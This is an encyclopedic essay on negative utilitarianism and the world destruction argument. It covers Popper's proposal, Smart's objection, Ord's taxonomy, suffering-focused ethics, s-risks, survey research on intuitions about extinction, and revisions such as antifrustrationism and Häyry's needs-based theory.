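# The World Destruction Argument Against Negative Utilitarianism, and the Fear That Suffering-Focused Altruists Would Act on It

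## Negative utilitarianism, suffering-focused ethics and s-risks

Negative utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative leads to less suffering. It descends from classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise happiness minus suffering, counting the two equally. Few professional philosophers have supported negative utilitarianism, and Toby Ord wrote in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) that he knew of no mainstream philosopher who ever had. Most people who have heard of the theory know it through the world destruction argument, an objection raised in 1958 by R. N. Smart, the philosopher who named the theory. A world without sentient life contains no suffering, so a negative utilitarian who could painlessly end all life would apparently have a duty to do it.

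The objection matters outside philosophy because some people give suffering special priority in their donations and careers, and others wonder what these people would do if they had the chance to destroy the world. But not everyone who prioritizes suffering is a negative utilitarian, and different versions of negative utilitarianism have quite different implications.

### Popper's proposal

Negative utilitarianism goes back to a few endnotes in Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), a defence of liberal democracy against totalitarianism. Popper suggested replacing the utilitarian formula "Maximize happiness" with a more modest demand, the least avoidable suffering for all. He wrote that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a man happier who is doing well anyway. He also denied that pleasure and pain lie on one continuous scale,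 on which enough pleasure cancels any given amount of pain, and he especially denied that one person's pleasure can make up for another person's pain. He wanted people to share unavoidable suffering, such as hunger when food is short, as equally as possible, which is a different aim from keeping the total low. He conceded that rational argument could not completely settle the matter.

Popper proposed the suffering formula as one of three principles of public policy. Another was tolerance towards everyone who is not intolerant, which for him included respect for other people's moral decisions. The third was the fight against tyranny, by which he meant protecting the other principles through legislation rather than relying on the goodwill of those in power. He worried that the happiness formula would tend to produce "a benevolent dictatorship". William Gorton, in the Internet Encyclopedia of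 Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, lists poverty, unemployment, national oppression, war and disease as the problems Popper had in mind, and adds that Popper expected people to agree more easily on fighting these than on what would make them happy. A government that killed its citizens to spare them pain would satisfy a literal reading of the suffering formula but violate the other two principles.

Popper took roughly this position when he answered Smart. According to Ord, Popper supposed that Smart's unpleasant conclusion would follow if "minimise suffering" were a criterion of right action, but he had meant it as a rule of thumb, alongside two others, and only for public policy. So Popper, who is usually credited with negative utilitarianism, was not a utilitarian of any kind.

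### What a criterion of right action does

Popper relied on the distinction between a rule of thumb and a criterion of right action. People follow a rule of thumb, such as "deal with the worst suffering first", because it usually works out well. If following it would work out terribly in some strange case, they can make an exception and keep the rule. A criterion of right action states what makes acts right, so it has to hold in every case, including cases no policymaker will ever face. An imaginary button that ends all life is therefore a fair test of a criterion but a poor objection to a rule of thumb.

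Negative and classical utilitarianism are both criteria in this sense, and they can lead to sharply different judgments of the same facts. Fabian Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* ("Different Versions of Negative Utilitarianism"), compares three possible worlds with two inhabitants each. The table gives each person's happiness and suffering, and the last column adds an empty world to Fricke's three.

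| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Empty world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person: happiness / suffering | 2 / 5 | 4 / 6 | 2 / 6 | none |
| Second person: happiness / suffering | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 6 / 1 | none |
| Happiness minus suffering | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total suffering | 6 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Of the three inhabited worlds, the classical utilitarian ranks World 3 first and World 1 last, while the negative utilitarian picks World 1. Moving from World 1 to World 3 adds one unit of suffering for the first person and three units of happiness for the second. A classical utilitarian thinks the added happiness outweighs the added suffering. Popper's remark about one man's pain and another man's pleasure was aimed at this sort of trade. If the empty world is also an option, the negative utilitarian prefers it to all three.

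### Four strengths of the view

Ord sorts negative utilitarians by how much weight they give to happiness when ranking outcomes. He was writing for friends in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money.

Absolute negative utilitarians give happiness no moral weight. Ord imagines a utopia, full of joy and free of suffering, whose people are about to lose nearly all their happiness and be left with muzak and potatoes. Nobody will suffer either way, so an absolute negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent the loss.

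Lexical negative utilitarians use happiness to break ties between outcomes with equal suffering, so they would save that utopia. But they also hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh even the slightest suffering. Suppose one inhabitant is about to prick her thumb on a rose thorn, and the only way to spare her is to reduce everyone to lives of muzak and potatoes. A lexical negative utilitarian would have to do so, even though she would happily put up with the prick to smell the rose.

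The lexical threshold view avoids that result by allowing happiness to outweigh minor suffering, while holding that there is some amount of suffering that no happiness can outweigh. Ord's example is the philosopher David Pearce, who wrote that no amount of happiness could justify the horrors of Auschwitz. Someone who agrees with Pearce can still accept that happiness outweighs the pain of the thorn.

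Ord's objection to the threshold view uses a long series of pains running from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If every pain in the series is only finitely many times worse than the one below it, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. The same reasoning applies to the number of people in pain. If enough happiness can outweigh a pinprick, and there is no ceiling on how much value more happiness can add, then some larger amount can outweigh the agony too. To block the argument, a defender of the threshold has to say either that at some point a tiny increase in intensity, or one more sufferer, makes things infinitely worse, or that the value of happiness has a ceiling. Ord finds all of these unintuitive, though he can imagine someone accepting one of them, so the argument doesn't refute the threshold view.

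Weak negative utilitarians drop the threshold and give suffering more weight than happiness, by some factor. Suppose the factor is three, and everyone is offered 10 units of happiness in return for 5 units of suffering. Everyone wants to accept, but the weak negative utilitarian counts the suffering as 15, gets a total of minus 5, and has to oppose the deal. In Fricke's example, World 3 ranks above World 1 if suffering counts for less than three times as much as happiness, and below it if suffering counts for more than that.

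Ord and Fricke both have doubts about where the units for comparing happiness and suffering come from. The obvious way to set them is to look at which trades people would accept for themselves. But then suffering already has whatever weight people give it, and multiplying it by three means overruling them about their own lives. Fricke thinks this would be justified only if people were making a very peculiar kind of mistake. A weak negative utilitarian can answer that the multiplier is a moral claim and has nothing to do with what is good for the person. That answer is coherent, as far as I can tell from Ord's discussion of the options, but it leaves her opposing trades that would make everyone better off. Ord regards this as the main argument against every version of the theory.

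### Suffering-focused ethics is the wider family

Suffering-focused ethics covers much more than these four positions. In *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding (2024) define it as giving "foremost priority" to reducing suffering, and note that the main concern is usually severe suffering, not discomfort. Their definition doesn't specify what a person may do to reduce it. A doctor might think that nothing matters more than relieving agony, but still think it wrong to kill a patient who wants to live, however much pain lies ahead of him, because he has rights or because she has a duty not to kill. She would hold a suffering-focused view without being a negative utilitarian.

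Knutsson (2023) holds a view of this kind. He thinks one should focus on reducing severe suffering and also behave well. He deliberately does not derive the second from the first, or either from an overarching theory. He considers ideas such as being considerate closer to the foundations of morality than any formula about outcomes.

Some people also look like negative utilitarians without holding even a suffering-focused theory. A classical utilitarian may spend all her money on relieving pain because she thinks it does more good there than in making contented people happier. Ord considers this perfectly reasonable and expects almost all classical utilitarians to agree. What someone works on is therefore weak evidence of which moral theory she holds.

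### Better, permitted, required

Arguments about ending the world tend to run together three claims:

- It would be better if there were no sentient life.
- Someone who could painlessly bring this about may do so.
- Someone who could painlessly bring this about should do so.

The first claim ranks outcomes, and the other two are about acts. Someone might think it would be better if a miser's fortune went to a hospital without thinking that anyone is permitted, let alone required, to steal it.

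Ord treats every form of negative utilitarianism as a ranking of outcomes combined with consequentialism, the view that the right act is whichever leads to the best outcome. So if an empty world is the best available outcome, a negative utilitarian must bring it about. An act can be permitted without being required only when outcomes tie for best. An absolute negative utilitarian may therefore end a utopia that contains no suffering or leave it alone, but a lexical one must leave it alone because happiness breaks the tie.

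Without consequentialism, each step needs its own argument. The doctor with a duty not to kill can accept the first claim and reject the others. Someone else might accept the first two but reject the third because no one can be obliged to do something so terrible.

The first claim also depends on which world the empty one is compared with. Absolute and lexical negative utilitarians rank an empty world above any world that contains suffering. Those who believe in a threshold do so only if some of the suffering passes it, though Pearce thinks everyday pain and despair already does. For weak negative utilitarians, the ranking depends on how much happiness and suffering a world contains and how much extra weight they give to suffering. They rank World 3 in the table above the empty world only if they count suffering less than about 1.14 times as much as happiness. Classical utilitarians also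 rank the empty world above some worlds, such as World 1. A classical utilitarian who believed that suffering outweighs happiness in most lives could accept the first claim about the actual world because of that factual belief alone.

All three claims concern a painless end to everything. What people should attempt with the means they actually have depends on much more than the ranking of outcomes.

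### S-risks and extinction risks

An extinction risk is a risk that humanity, or all intelligent life originating on Earth, dies out. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond what has existed on Earth so far. If a virus killed every human being within a month, that would be a horrible extinction, but the suffering would not be astronomical in scale. If humanity instead flourished, settled thousands of other planets and built factory farms on all of them, it would not be extinct, but there would be vastly more suffering than Earth has ever held.

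People can work to prevent s-risks without doing anything about human extinction, and vice versa. But the two are connected, because an extinct species cannot spread suffering to other planets. People who care mainly about s-risks therefore have to say what they think about human survival, and people who care mainly about survival have a reason to ask them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute that studies s-risks from emerging technologies, opened in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute and changed its name in March 2020, according to its EA Forum entry. It began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity that ceased operations in 2025. It is now an independent charity in London, according to its *Transparency* page of October 2026. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which published Knutsson and Vinding's introduction, is a separate organisation.

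## The argument and the cases it rests on

In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) imagined a ruler who controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and negative utilitarianism implies that the ruler has a duty to use it. But Smart wrote that "we should assuredly regard such an action as wicked". He thought a classical utilitarian could explain why, because many of the lives destroyed would have contained a good deal of enjoyment.

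Smart, a Scottish scholar of religion known as Ninian, made this argument in two pages of the philosophy journal *Mind*. He counted only the people alive on the day of the destruction, and the argument works if they would otherwise suffer at all. He didn't have to predict humanity's future or claim that most lives are miserable.

Smart also argued that, under the theory, a painless murder would benefit its victim by sparing him all future suffering. The family would grieve, but a consistent negative utilitarian would have to call grief out of sympathy for the victim irrational. Families might lose a breadwinner and society might become chaotic, but the state could manage that by licensing murders. The murders needn't be painless, because most people have enough toothache and illness ahead of them to outweigh "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back". Ord adds that on most versions of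 the theory, the best healthcare system would be the one that saves the fewest lives.

Smart admitted that his example "does not quite work as it stands" against Popper, since blowing up the world might violate Popper's other two principles, tolerance and resistance to tyranny. He replied that these principles aren't basic. In his view, we oppose tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and there would be no long run if the world were destroyed. He added that even if the principles are basic, anyone who takes the reduction of suffering seriously should override them in this case. The first reply works against people who value tolerance only because it reduces suffering. The second is weaker, because Popper could deny that reducing suffering always takes priority over the other principles, and Smart gave no reason why it should.

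Knutsson's *The World Destruction Argument* (2019) traces the objection back before Smart to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who published it in his 1955 book *Fyra dygder* ("Four Virtues"). Hedenius directed it against his own moral theory, a form of consequentialism on which goods cannot make up for certain evils, which is close to the lexical threshold view. Most philosophers who have used the argument since then aimed it at a theory they did not hold, and many of them favoured classical utilitarianism.

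One of these was Smart's brother, the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. The two are easy to confuse because J. J. C. Smart returned to the case in a paper with the same title, *Negative utilitarianism* (1989). It appeared in a collection honouring John Watkins, who had defended Popper against the objection in the 1960s. J. J. C. Smart thought that a classical utilitarian would blow up the world only if she were a pessimist who, like Schopenhauer, believed that sentient beings are mostly more miserable than happy. Knutsson disagrees, because a classical utilitarian might also have to kill everyone to make room for happier beings.

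### The argument in steps

The world destruction argument has five steps:

1. An act is right if and only if no available alternative leads to less suffering.
2. If the ruler uses the weapon, there will be less suffering than if he does anything else.
3. So it is right for the ruler to use the weapon, and wrong not to.
4. It would be wrong for the ruler to use the weapon.
5. So the criterion in step 1 is false.

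Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and step 4 contradicts it. Anyone who keeps the criterion must deny either that using the weapon would leave the least suffering or that it would be wrong.

The details of the weapon are meant to make step 2 hard to deny. It is instant, so nobody has time to panic or resist. It is painless, so the ruler doesn't have to weigh the pain of dying against the pain of living on. It kills everyone, so no survivors mourn or starve. The ruler must also be certain that it will work, since a failed attempt could leave a maimed and terrified population behind. Smart's claim that using the weapon is "bound to diminish suffering" is true only if it can't fail.

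He was less careful about who dies. The ruler's weapon destroys only the human race, but by the end of the note a "benevolent world-exploder" is saving the other animals as well. Killing only the humans would leave the animals' suffering in place and might add to it, so Knutsson states the argument for both cases, all humans and all sentient beings on Earth.

Even with these details, the victims still want to live, and the ruler hasn't asked them. Since the weapon causes no pain, whatever seems wrong about using it must be something else. It could be the happiness that people lose, the killing itself, the ruler's deciding for everyone, or the end of everything humanity has built. Smart mentioned lost happiness. In a footnote, he also wondered whether conscious experience is so remarkable in itself that it would be wrong to deprive the unborn of it, though he found the metaphysics of this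 feeling odd. Step 4 doesn't depend on which explanation is correct, but the choice of a replacement theory does. Counting happiness, as classical utilitarianism does, fixes the problem if it is lost happiness but not if it is the killing.

Popper avoided the argument by denying that he had ever proposed a criterion like the one in step 1. *From The Decrease of Suffering to The Destruction of The World* (Tabatabaei, 2026) recounts that in 1963 H. B. Acton and John Watkins, two philosophers sympathetic to Popper, accused Smart of confusing the reduction of suffering with its elimination. J. J. C. Smart retorted that this was like claiming that zero is not a number. He was right about the criterion. If 6 units of suffering are better than 7, then none is better than 6, and someone who wants the least suffering must choose none if it is achievable. Acton and Watkins might have had another principle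 in mind, perhaps that we should relieve people's suffering while they live, but that is a different theory from the one Smart was attacking.

Other defenders deny step 2 by pointing out that nobody has such a weapon and that a real attempt would cause enormous suffering. Both points may well be true, but they don't change what the criterion requires of the ruler. A few people accept that the ruler should use the weapon, and so deny step 4. Knutsson's own reply disputes the common inference that classical utilitarianism is therefore the better theory, but none of the five steps.

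One can also distrust the intuition behind step 4 without having the opposite intuition. J. J. C. Smart appears to have held that an awful implication in an extreme case doesn't refute a moral principle the way an observation can refute a scientific hypothesis. His main complaint about negative utilitarianism was that it leaves out the value of enjoyment. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish utilitarian, thinks that a doctor ought to kill one healthy patient if her organs would save five others and there were no bad side effects. He explains our horror at this as an evolved reluctance to kill people at close quarters with physical force. That explanation doesn't easily apply to the ruler, who never touches anyone. In an appendix he cut from the published article, Knutsson wrote that he knew of no argument that intuitions about killing to reduce suffering are more or less reliable than intuitions about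 killing to increase happiness.

Tabatabaei thinks the usual replies miss the danger that people who care only about reducing suffering might gradually turn to removing those who suffer. He cites parents who killed their children to protect them from a future they imagined as unbearable, and Jonestown and Heaven's Gate, two groups that withdrew from society step by step and ended in mass suicide. These cases show that some people kill to spare others suffering. But Tabatabaei doesn't claim that any of them were negative utilitarians, and both groups had plenty of other beliefs that could explain what they did, so the cases are weak evidence about how accepting the criterion affects people. This would also be a different sort of objection, since a criterion can be dangerous to teach without being false.

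### A worked example

Suppose the future holds 1,000 units of happiness and 100 units of suffering, while painless destruction leaves neither. In a third option, the destruction itself causes 5 units of suffering. The table shows how four people would score these three options. Each prefers the option with the highest score.

| | The future goes ahead | Painless destruction | Destruction causing 5 units of suffering |
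|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute negative utilitarian | −100 | 0 | −5 |
| Weak negative utilitarian, suffering counts 3 times as much | 700 | 0 | −15 |
| Weak negative utilitarian, suffering counts 12 times as much | −200 | 0 | −60 |
| Classical utilitarian | 900 | 0 | −5 |

Absolute and lexical negative utilitarians both prefer painless destruction because it involves less suffering. A weak negative utilitarian prefers it only if she counts suffering more than 10 times as much as happiness. A classical utilitarian would prefer it only if the suffering exceeded the happiness, which would take more than 10 times as much suffering as the example contains. For someone who believes in a threshold, the answer depends on what the 100 units are made of. She prefers destruction if they include suffering that no happiness can outweigh, but probably doesn't if they are all headaches and disappointments.

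If destruction causes 5 units of suffering, the absolute negative utilitarian still prefers it to letting the future go ahead, and would even at 99 units. For a weak negative utilitarian, the weight needed to favour destruction rises from 10 to a little over 10.5. Ord makes this kind of comparison when he writes that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", because the violence would cause little suffering compared with everyday life.

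So the phrase depends partly on a factual estimate. If the violence caused 150 units of suffering, the same person would have to leave the world intact. A risk of failure can have the same effect. Suppose the weapon has a 90% chance of working painlessly and a 10% chance of leaving survivors who go through 2,000 units of suffering. The expected suffering is then 200 units, twice as much as if the ruler does nothing. But the more future suffering someone expects, the more violence the criterion permits to prevent it.

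Knutsson thinks phrases like Ord's have been important in the case against negative utilitarianism because they make negative utilitarians look like dangerous fanatics. He separates the world destruction argument from the general complaint that the theory gives suffering too much weight. That complaint would apply equally to someone nobody would fear, such as a person who peacefully gave up a great deal of happiness to prevent a little pain.

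### Paradise with a pinprick

The ruler's world contains torture and famine, and some people might defend ending it as the lesser evil. That defense doesn't work in a harder variant, which Knutsson takes from David Pearce's *The Pinprick Argument* (2005). In this variant, the world has become a paradise, but some suffering remains, perhaps a single mild and brief pain. Someone can kill everyone in it instantly and painlessly. Absolute and lexical negative utilitarians have to say that killing everyone would be right.

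The case resembles Ord's rose thorn, except that here the inhabitants die. It is harder to accept than Smart's original, but it counts against fewer views. Someone who believes in a threshold need not destroy the paradise, since a pinprick falls well below it. Neither must a weak negative utilitarian, unless she gives suffering an absurdly high weight. If the paradise holds a million units of happiness and the pinprick is a hundredth of a unit of suffering, she would have to count suffering more than 100 million times as much as happiness.

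The killing would also have to be painless. If it hurt as much as two pinpricks, it would cause more suffering than it prevented, and even an absolute negative utilitarian would have to spare the paradise. Violent destruction can reduce suffering only in a world with a lot of suffering ahead of it, so no version of the argument can combine the most alarming feature of Ord's, the violence, with the most absurd feature of Pearce's, destroying a paradise to prevent a pinprick.

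### How widely people share the judgement

Smart offered no evidence that "we" would regard the ruler's act as wicked. A survey could show whether people make that judgement, and perhaps why, but not whether it is correct. Psychologists have asked people a similar question about how bad human extinction would be.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 143 (78%) said it would. The better participants expected the future to be, the worse they considered extinction (a correlation of 0.51).

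Schubert and colleagues then tried to find out what people think is bad about extinction, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the basic version, 257 British participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. The 213 who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who think mainly about the deaths will choose the first difference, while those who think mainly about the lost future will choose the second, because humanity can recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction.

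Other participants answered the same questions about altered versions. The table shows the share who thought going from 80% to everyone was the greater difference, first in the British sample (1,251 people) and then in an American sample (855).

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
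| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity goes on to a utopia unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% |

All the increases were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the United States. Without prompting, most participants seem to think first about the people who die. Smart's explanation, that the ruler destroys future enjoyment, matters much more to them once someone describes a happy future. But a few sentences of description raised the British figure from 23% to 77%, so neither number is strong evidence of a settled view.

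In the basic British version, about one in six participants ranked the outcomes in some other order, and Schubert and colleagues didn't ask them the follow-up question. That group would include anyone who preferred a quick end for everyone to a world of bereaved survivors.

A newer study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), let people answer "neither good nor bad". It surveyed two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and a Chinese sample of 143. In each sample, 66% to 70% said that human extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, 6.5% to 9% said it would be good, and 21% to 27% said neither.

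Most participants had been picturing a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, whereas Smart's weapon kills painlessly. When asked about painless extinction, they considered it less bad than painful extinction, but on average still bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The average answer therefore supports the idea that something besides pain makes extinction bad. Still, about a third of people did not call extinction bad, which is a large minority for a case that philosophers often treat as obvious. Some of them may still think it wicked for a ruler to cause it.

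Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked more directly how people weigh happiness against suffering. In one experiment with 474 Americans, some participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, each either extremely happy, as if falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as if under torture. They then said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one, whereas an absolute negative utilitarian would need all 1,000 to be happy.

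Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love, so Caviola and colleagues ran another experiment in which both feelings were mild and equally intense. The 278 participants had to accept this before answering. The average fell to about 62%, or roughly 1.5 to 1, and the most common answer was 51%. People still gave suffering extra weight on average, though many gave it none.

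If these ratios were weights, the average participant would be a weak negative utilitarian with a factor somewhere between 1.5 and 3, far below the 10 needed to favour destruction in the worked example. But a third experiment gives good reason not to read them so literally. It showed 356 people a scale from −100 for the worst suffering imaginable to +100 for the greatest bliss, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. If the happy people are at +1 and the unhappy people at −100, a classical utilitarian needs more than 99% to be happy. Participants who compared mild happiness with extreme suffering asked for 82% on average. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, a classical utilitarian would need only about 1%, but participants asked for 62%. They adjusted their answers in the right direction, but by far less than the difference in intensity required. David Reinstein, summing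 up two outside evaluations of the study, called it a strong start that needs further follow-up.

All these questions were about outcomes, but step 4 is about an act. Caviola and colleagues note that people often refuse to bring about an outcome they consider better. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites another result from the same research. Asked when they would push a button to create a new world, people wanted on average about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. In an earlier pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, 14 people could press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All 14 refused, and 13 said no number of happy people would be enough.

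When people have to act, their choices seem more likely to reflect an objection to causing harm than a nearly absolute negative utilitarianism. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, a 2022 review, finds that most people accept rules against harming humans and animals that hold even when breaking them would do more good. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, compared torture with killing in three studies with 472 participants in total. People thought it worse to torture an animal than to kill it, but for human victims the gap shrank or reversed. It would be hard to explain why killing a person could seem worse than torturing one if people cared only about suffering. The results also suggest that people might object less to a weapon that painlessly killed only animals, though nobody asked them about killing on that scale.

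So the judgement that the ruler acts wrongly probably rests at least partly on a rule against killing. This makes step 4 easier to defend, because people could keep the judgement even if they came to believe that an empty world would be better. But it makes Smart's preferred alternative less attractive, because classical utilitarianism also has no such rule. Under that view, the ruler should put the weapon away only if using it would destroy enough happiness to outweigh the suffering it would prevent.

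## Replies that revise the moral theory or accept its conclusion

If the ruler's weapon works as Smart described, step 2 is true. A negative utilitarian can then deny step 4 and say that the ruler should use the weapon. Or she can give up the criterion in step 1 and look for another that still gives suffering priority.

### Accepting that the ruler should use the weapon

According to Knutsson, perhaps the best thing a negative utilitarian can say in the ruler's defense is that killing everyone would be regrettable but the lesser evil. Killing to prevent something worse is among the kinds of killing people object to least. They put down badly injured animals, and they accept that a police officer may shoot someone about to commit murder and that soldiers may kill to prevent more violence.

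Putting down an injured animal ends its own agony, and the would-be murderer has made himself a threat, but most of the ruler's victims are neither in agony nor threatening anyone. They are more like bystanders killed to save other people from torture, and most people would object to that. So the defence needs a further claim, for instance that the victims wouldn't lose much.

Knutsson argues that sentient beings on Earth fare terribly overall. As part of his evidence, he cites two experts' ratings of the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. The agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave caged laying hens −8, and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields gave them −7. For chickens raised for meat, Norwood gave a 3 and Shields a −8. Knutsson finds Norwood too optimistic, but the 11-point gap shows how much such ratings depend on who makes them. Even if the lower scores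 are right, they are a reason to close chicken farms, but they don't make it any less bad to kill people who enjoy their lives.

Knutsson's other argument, that there is no positive well-being and never will be, would apply to those people too. He thinks an experience can be bad, as torture is, or free of anything bad, but never better than that. He might call an afternoon at a spa pleasant, but he would only mean that it involved less discomfort than usual. After major accomplishments, he has mainly felt relief, sometimes mixed with excitement about what to do next. If he is right, painless killing doesn't deprive anyone of positive experiences, and Smart's explanation of why the ruler acts wickedly fails.

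Many people would say they have felt something much better than relief. Knutsson replies that they may be misremembering or misjudging their feelings, but he doesn't rely on this. He thinks people can choose whether to call an experience positive, so the disagreement is about how to label experiences, and he is unsure what more anyone can say about it. This makes his view hard to refute but gives others little reason to accept it. If the label is a choice, a woman in love can choose to call her experience good, and then she would lose something good by dying.

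People's behaviour also seems to count against Knutsson. Fricke notes that people accept pain for tattoos, cosmetic surgery and sport, and will run through cold rain for ten minutes to see a film. Ord makes the same point about people who sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, Vinding suggests that people do these things largely to avoid something unpleasant, such as boredom, cravings or the embarrassment of arriving late. That may be true of some theatregoers, but one can always suggest another hidden discomfort, so it's hard to say what behaviour would count against this explanation.

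Vinding also thinks that cases like Ord's rose thorn exploit a bias towards the status quo. If no world existed yet, and someone could create either a perfectly untroubled world or a blissful one with a pinprick in it, he argues, choosing the untroubled world would seem less strange. That may be so, but the ruler isn't choosing which world to create. The people he would kill already exist and want to go on living. Even if Knutsson is right about happiness and Vinding is right about the bias, they have shown at most that an empty world would be better. It could still be wrong to kill everyone, or to make that decision on their behalf.

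### Keeping the criterion but never acting on it

Some utilitarians distinguish between what makes an act right and how people should decide what to do. On this view, which Knutsson traces to the philosopher R. M. Hare, people who try to calculate the consequences of each act often produce worse ones. They do better if they develop good character traits and internalise ordinary moral rules, such as the rule against killing. A negative utilitarian who had done this thoroughly would not use the weapon.

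But the criterion in step 1 would stay the same, as Knutsson points out, so using the weapon would still be right. Her training would only ensure that she acts wrongly in this case. The reply therefore doesn't deny any of the five steps.

Knutsson adds that the best character traits vary from person to person. If killing everyone could be right, he says, it would probably be best for at least someone, such as a president, a dictator or a corporate leader, to be prepared to do it in special circumstances. Smart's ruler fits that description. If the theory allows people to calculate on rare occasions, it surely allows them to do so when deciding the fate of everyone on Earth.

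A defender could answer that real rulers make mistakes, and that a ruler prepared to kill everyone is more likely to do so when it's wrong than when it's right. That sounds plausible, but the argument is about what Smart's ruler should do, and he knows that his weapon will work.

Indirect utilitarianism helps explain how someone could accept the negative utilitarian criterion and still be safe to live with. Vinding makes a related distinction between theoretical and practical implications when he answers Ord's claims about murder and healthcare. Ord suggested that negative utilitarians should copy the health policies of failed states. Vinding thinks Belgium and the Netherlands would be better models, because patients there can get a wide range of painkillers and voluntary euthanasia. He also expects the theory to imply that we should prevent the deaths of people who want to live. If he is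 right, negative utilitarians would be much less alarming in practice than Ord suggests. But this would not answer Smart's objection that their criterion is false, because a false criterion can still lead people to behave well.

### Counting frustrated preferences and needs

Perhaps killing people painlessly is bad for them because they want to live. Fricke considers replacing the criterion in step 1 with antifrustrationism, a name he takes from the philosopher Christoph Fehige. On this view, we should minimise unfulfilled preferences, taking into account how strong they are. Most people strongly prefer to go on living, so killing them is a serious harm even if they feel nothing. The theory also deals well with the paradise that contains a single pinprick, because its inhabitants would much rather keep living than avoid the pinprick.

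The ruler's case is harder. Once everyone is dead, nobody is left to feel frustrated, so the theory has to count a preference as unfulfilled even if the person who had it no longer exists. Suppose it does, and killing someone counts as 100 units of frustration, whereas an ordinary life contains 10. If the population stays the same size, ten generations of ordinary lives contain as much frustration as killing everyone alive today. With eleven or more generations, using the weapon would result in less frustration than letting humanity continue.

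An antifrustrationist can't avoid this by ignoring people who don't exist yet. As Fricke explains, the theory treats a child's future frustrations as a reason not to conceive it. So the problem returns, though the ruler now has a duty to kill only if he expects a long future.

Fricke repairs the theory by counting only the unfulfilled preferences that the agent could have fulfilled by choosing differently. Parents can't prevent all of a child's disappointments, so the unavoidable ones no longer count against having the child. For the ruler, the ordinary disappointments of future generations would not count either, but the wishes of people alive now still would.

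But Fricke makes an exception for children who would prefer never to have been conceived. He thinks it's wrong to conceive them because their parents could easily have fulfilled that preference. The ruler could also fulfill it for every future person whose life will be unbearable, so if there will be enough of these people, he should use the weapon after all. This is still a big improvement on Smart's version, in which a little toothache is enough to justify killing everyone.

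Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, makes a larger change. He recognises two fundamental needs, to avoid suffering and to rule oneself, and considers it equally bad to frustrate either. He also drops the requirement to always minimise the total. If helping some people would frustrate the fundamental needs of others, he leaves the matter to a broader ethical inquiry. He admits that this constraint takes him beyond the usual scope of utilitarianism.

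Häyry asks a series of questions to determine whether anyone has a duty to help. If the people whose needs are at stake accept the frustration of those needs, nobody has a duty to intervene. If they don't accept it but can help themselves, it would be prudent for them to do so, but still no one has a moral duty to act. If they can't, others have a provisional duty to help them, which becomes firm only if helping wouldn't frustrate someone else's fundamental needs.

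Häyry applies this to a person who could make humankind vanish by pushing a "Big Red Button". He grants that suffering and frustration will continue as long as humankind exists, but he thinks nobody has a duty to push the button if humankind accepts this. In his view, people who disagree may end their own lives but nobody else's. If all humans agreed to die out, he would consider that rational, though still not a duty. He is less sure about other animals, which can't make such a decision. Since they usually try to stay alive, he thinks it safer to assume they want to survive.

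In Häyry's theory, humankind's acceptance of its situation, rather than the need for self-rule, stops the ruler from bringing about extinction. If Häyry added up both kinds of frustration and minimised the total, the calculation for antifrustrationism would apply again, because instant extinction would prevent all later violations of people's autonomy as well as all later suffering. But it's doubtful whether humankind can accept the situation for everyone, since a prisoner under torture hasn't accepted anything and people who don't exist yet can't.

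When Häyry discusses having children, he does count the needs of the future children. He concludes that people have a strong provisional duty not to reproduce. Because the parents' needs conflict with this duty, he leaves the final judgement to the broader inquiry. If he treated the button the same way, he would have to defer that case too. The ruler would still have no duty to kill everyone, but the theory wouldn't explain why killing them would be wrong.

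Häyry defends his theory by saying that it agrees, or almost agrees, with liberal public opinion on six of nine contested issues, compared with three for a theory that counts only suffering. But he judges public opinion from his own experience, and he had adjusted the theory to fit his intuitions about such issues, so the agreement is weak evidence that the theory is true.

### Letting happiness count

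Another option is to give happiness some weight. Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist endorsed the world destruction argument but also described themselves as belonging to the "negative utilitarian family". These views are consistent if the two philosophers reject the absolute version of negative utilitarianism and accept a weak one. Vinding mentions Arrhenius and Bykvist among several counterexamples to Ord's claim that no mainstream philosopher has supported negative utilitarianism.

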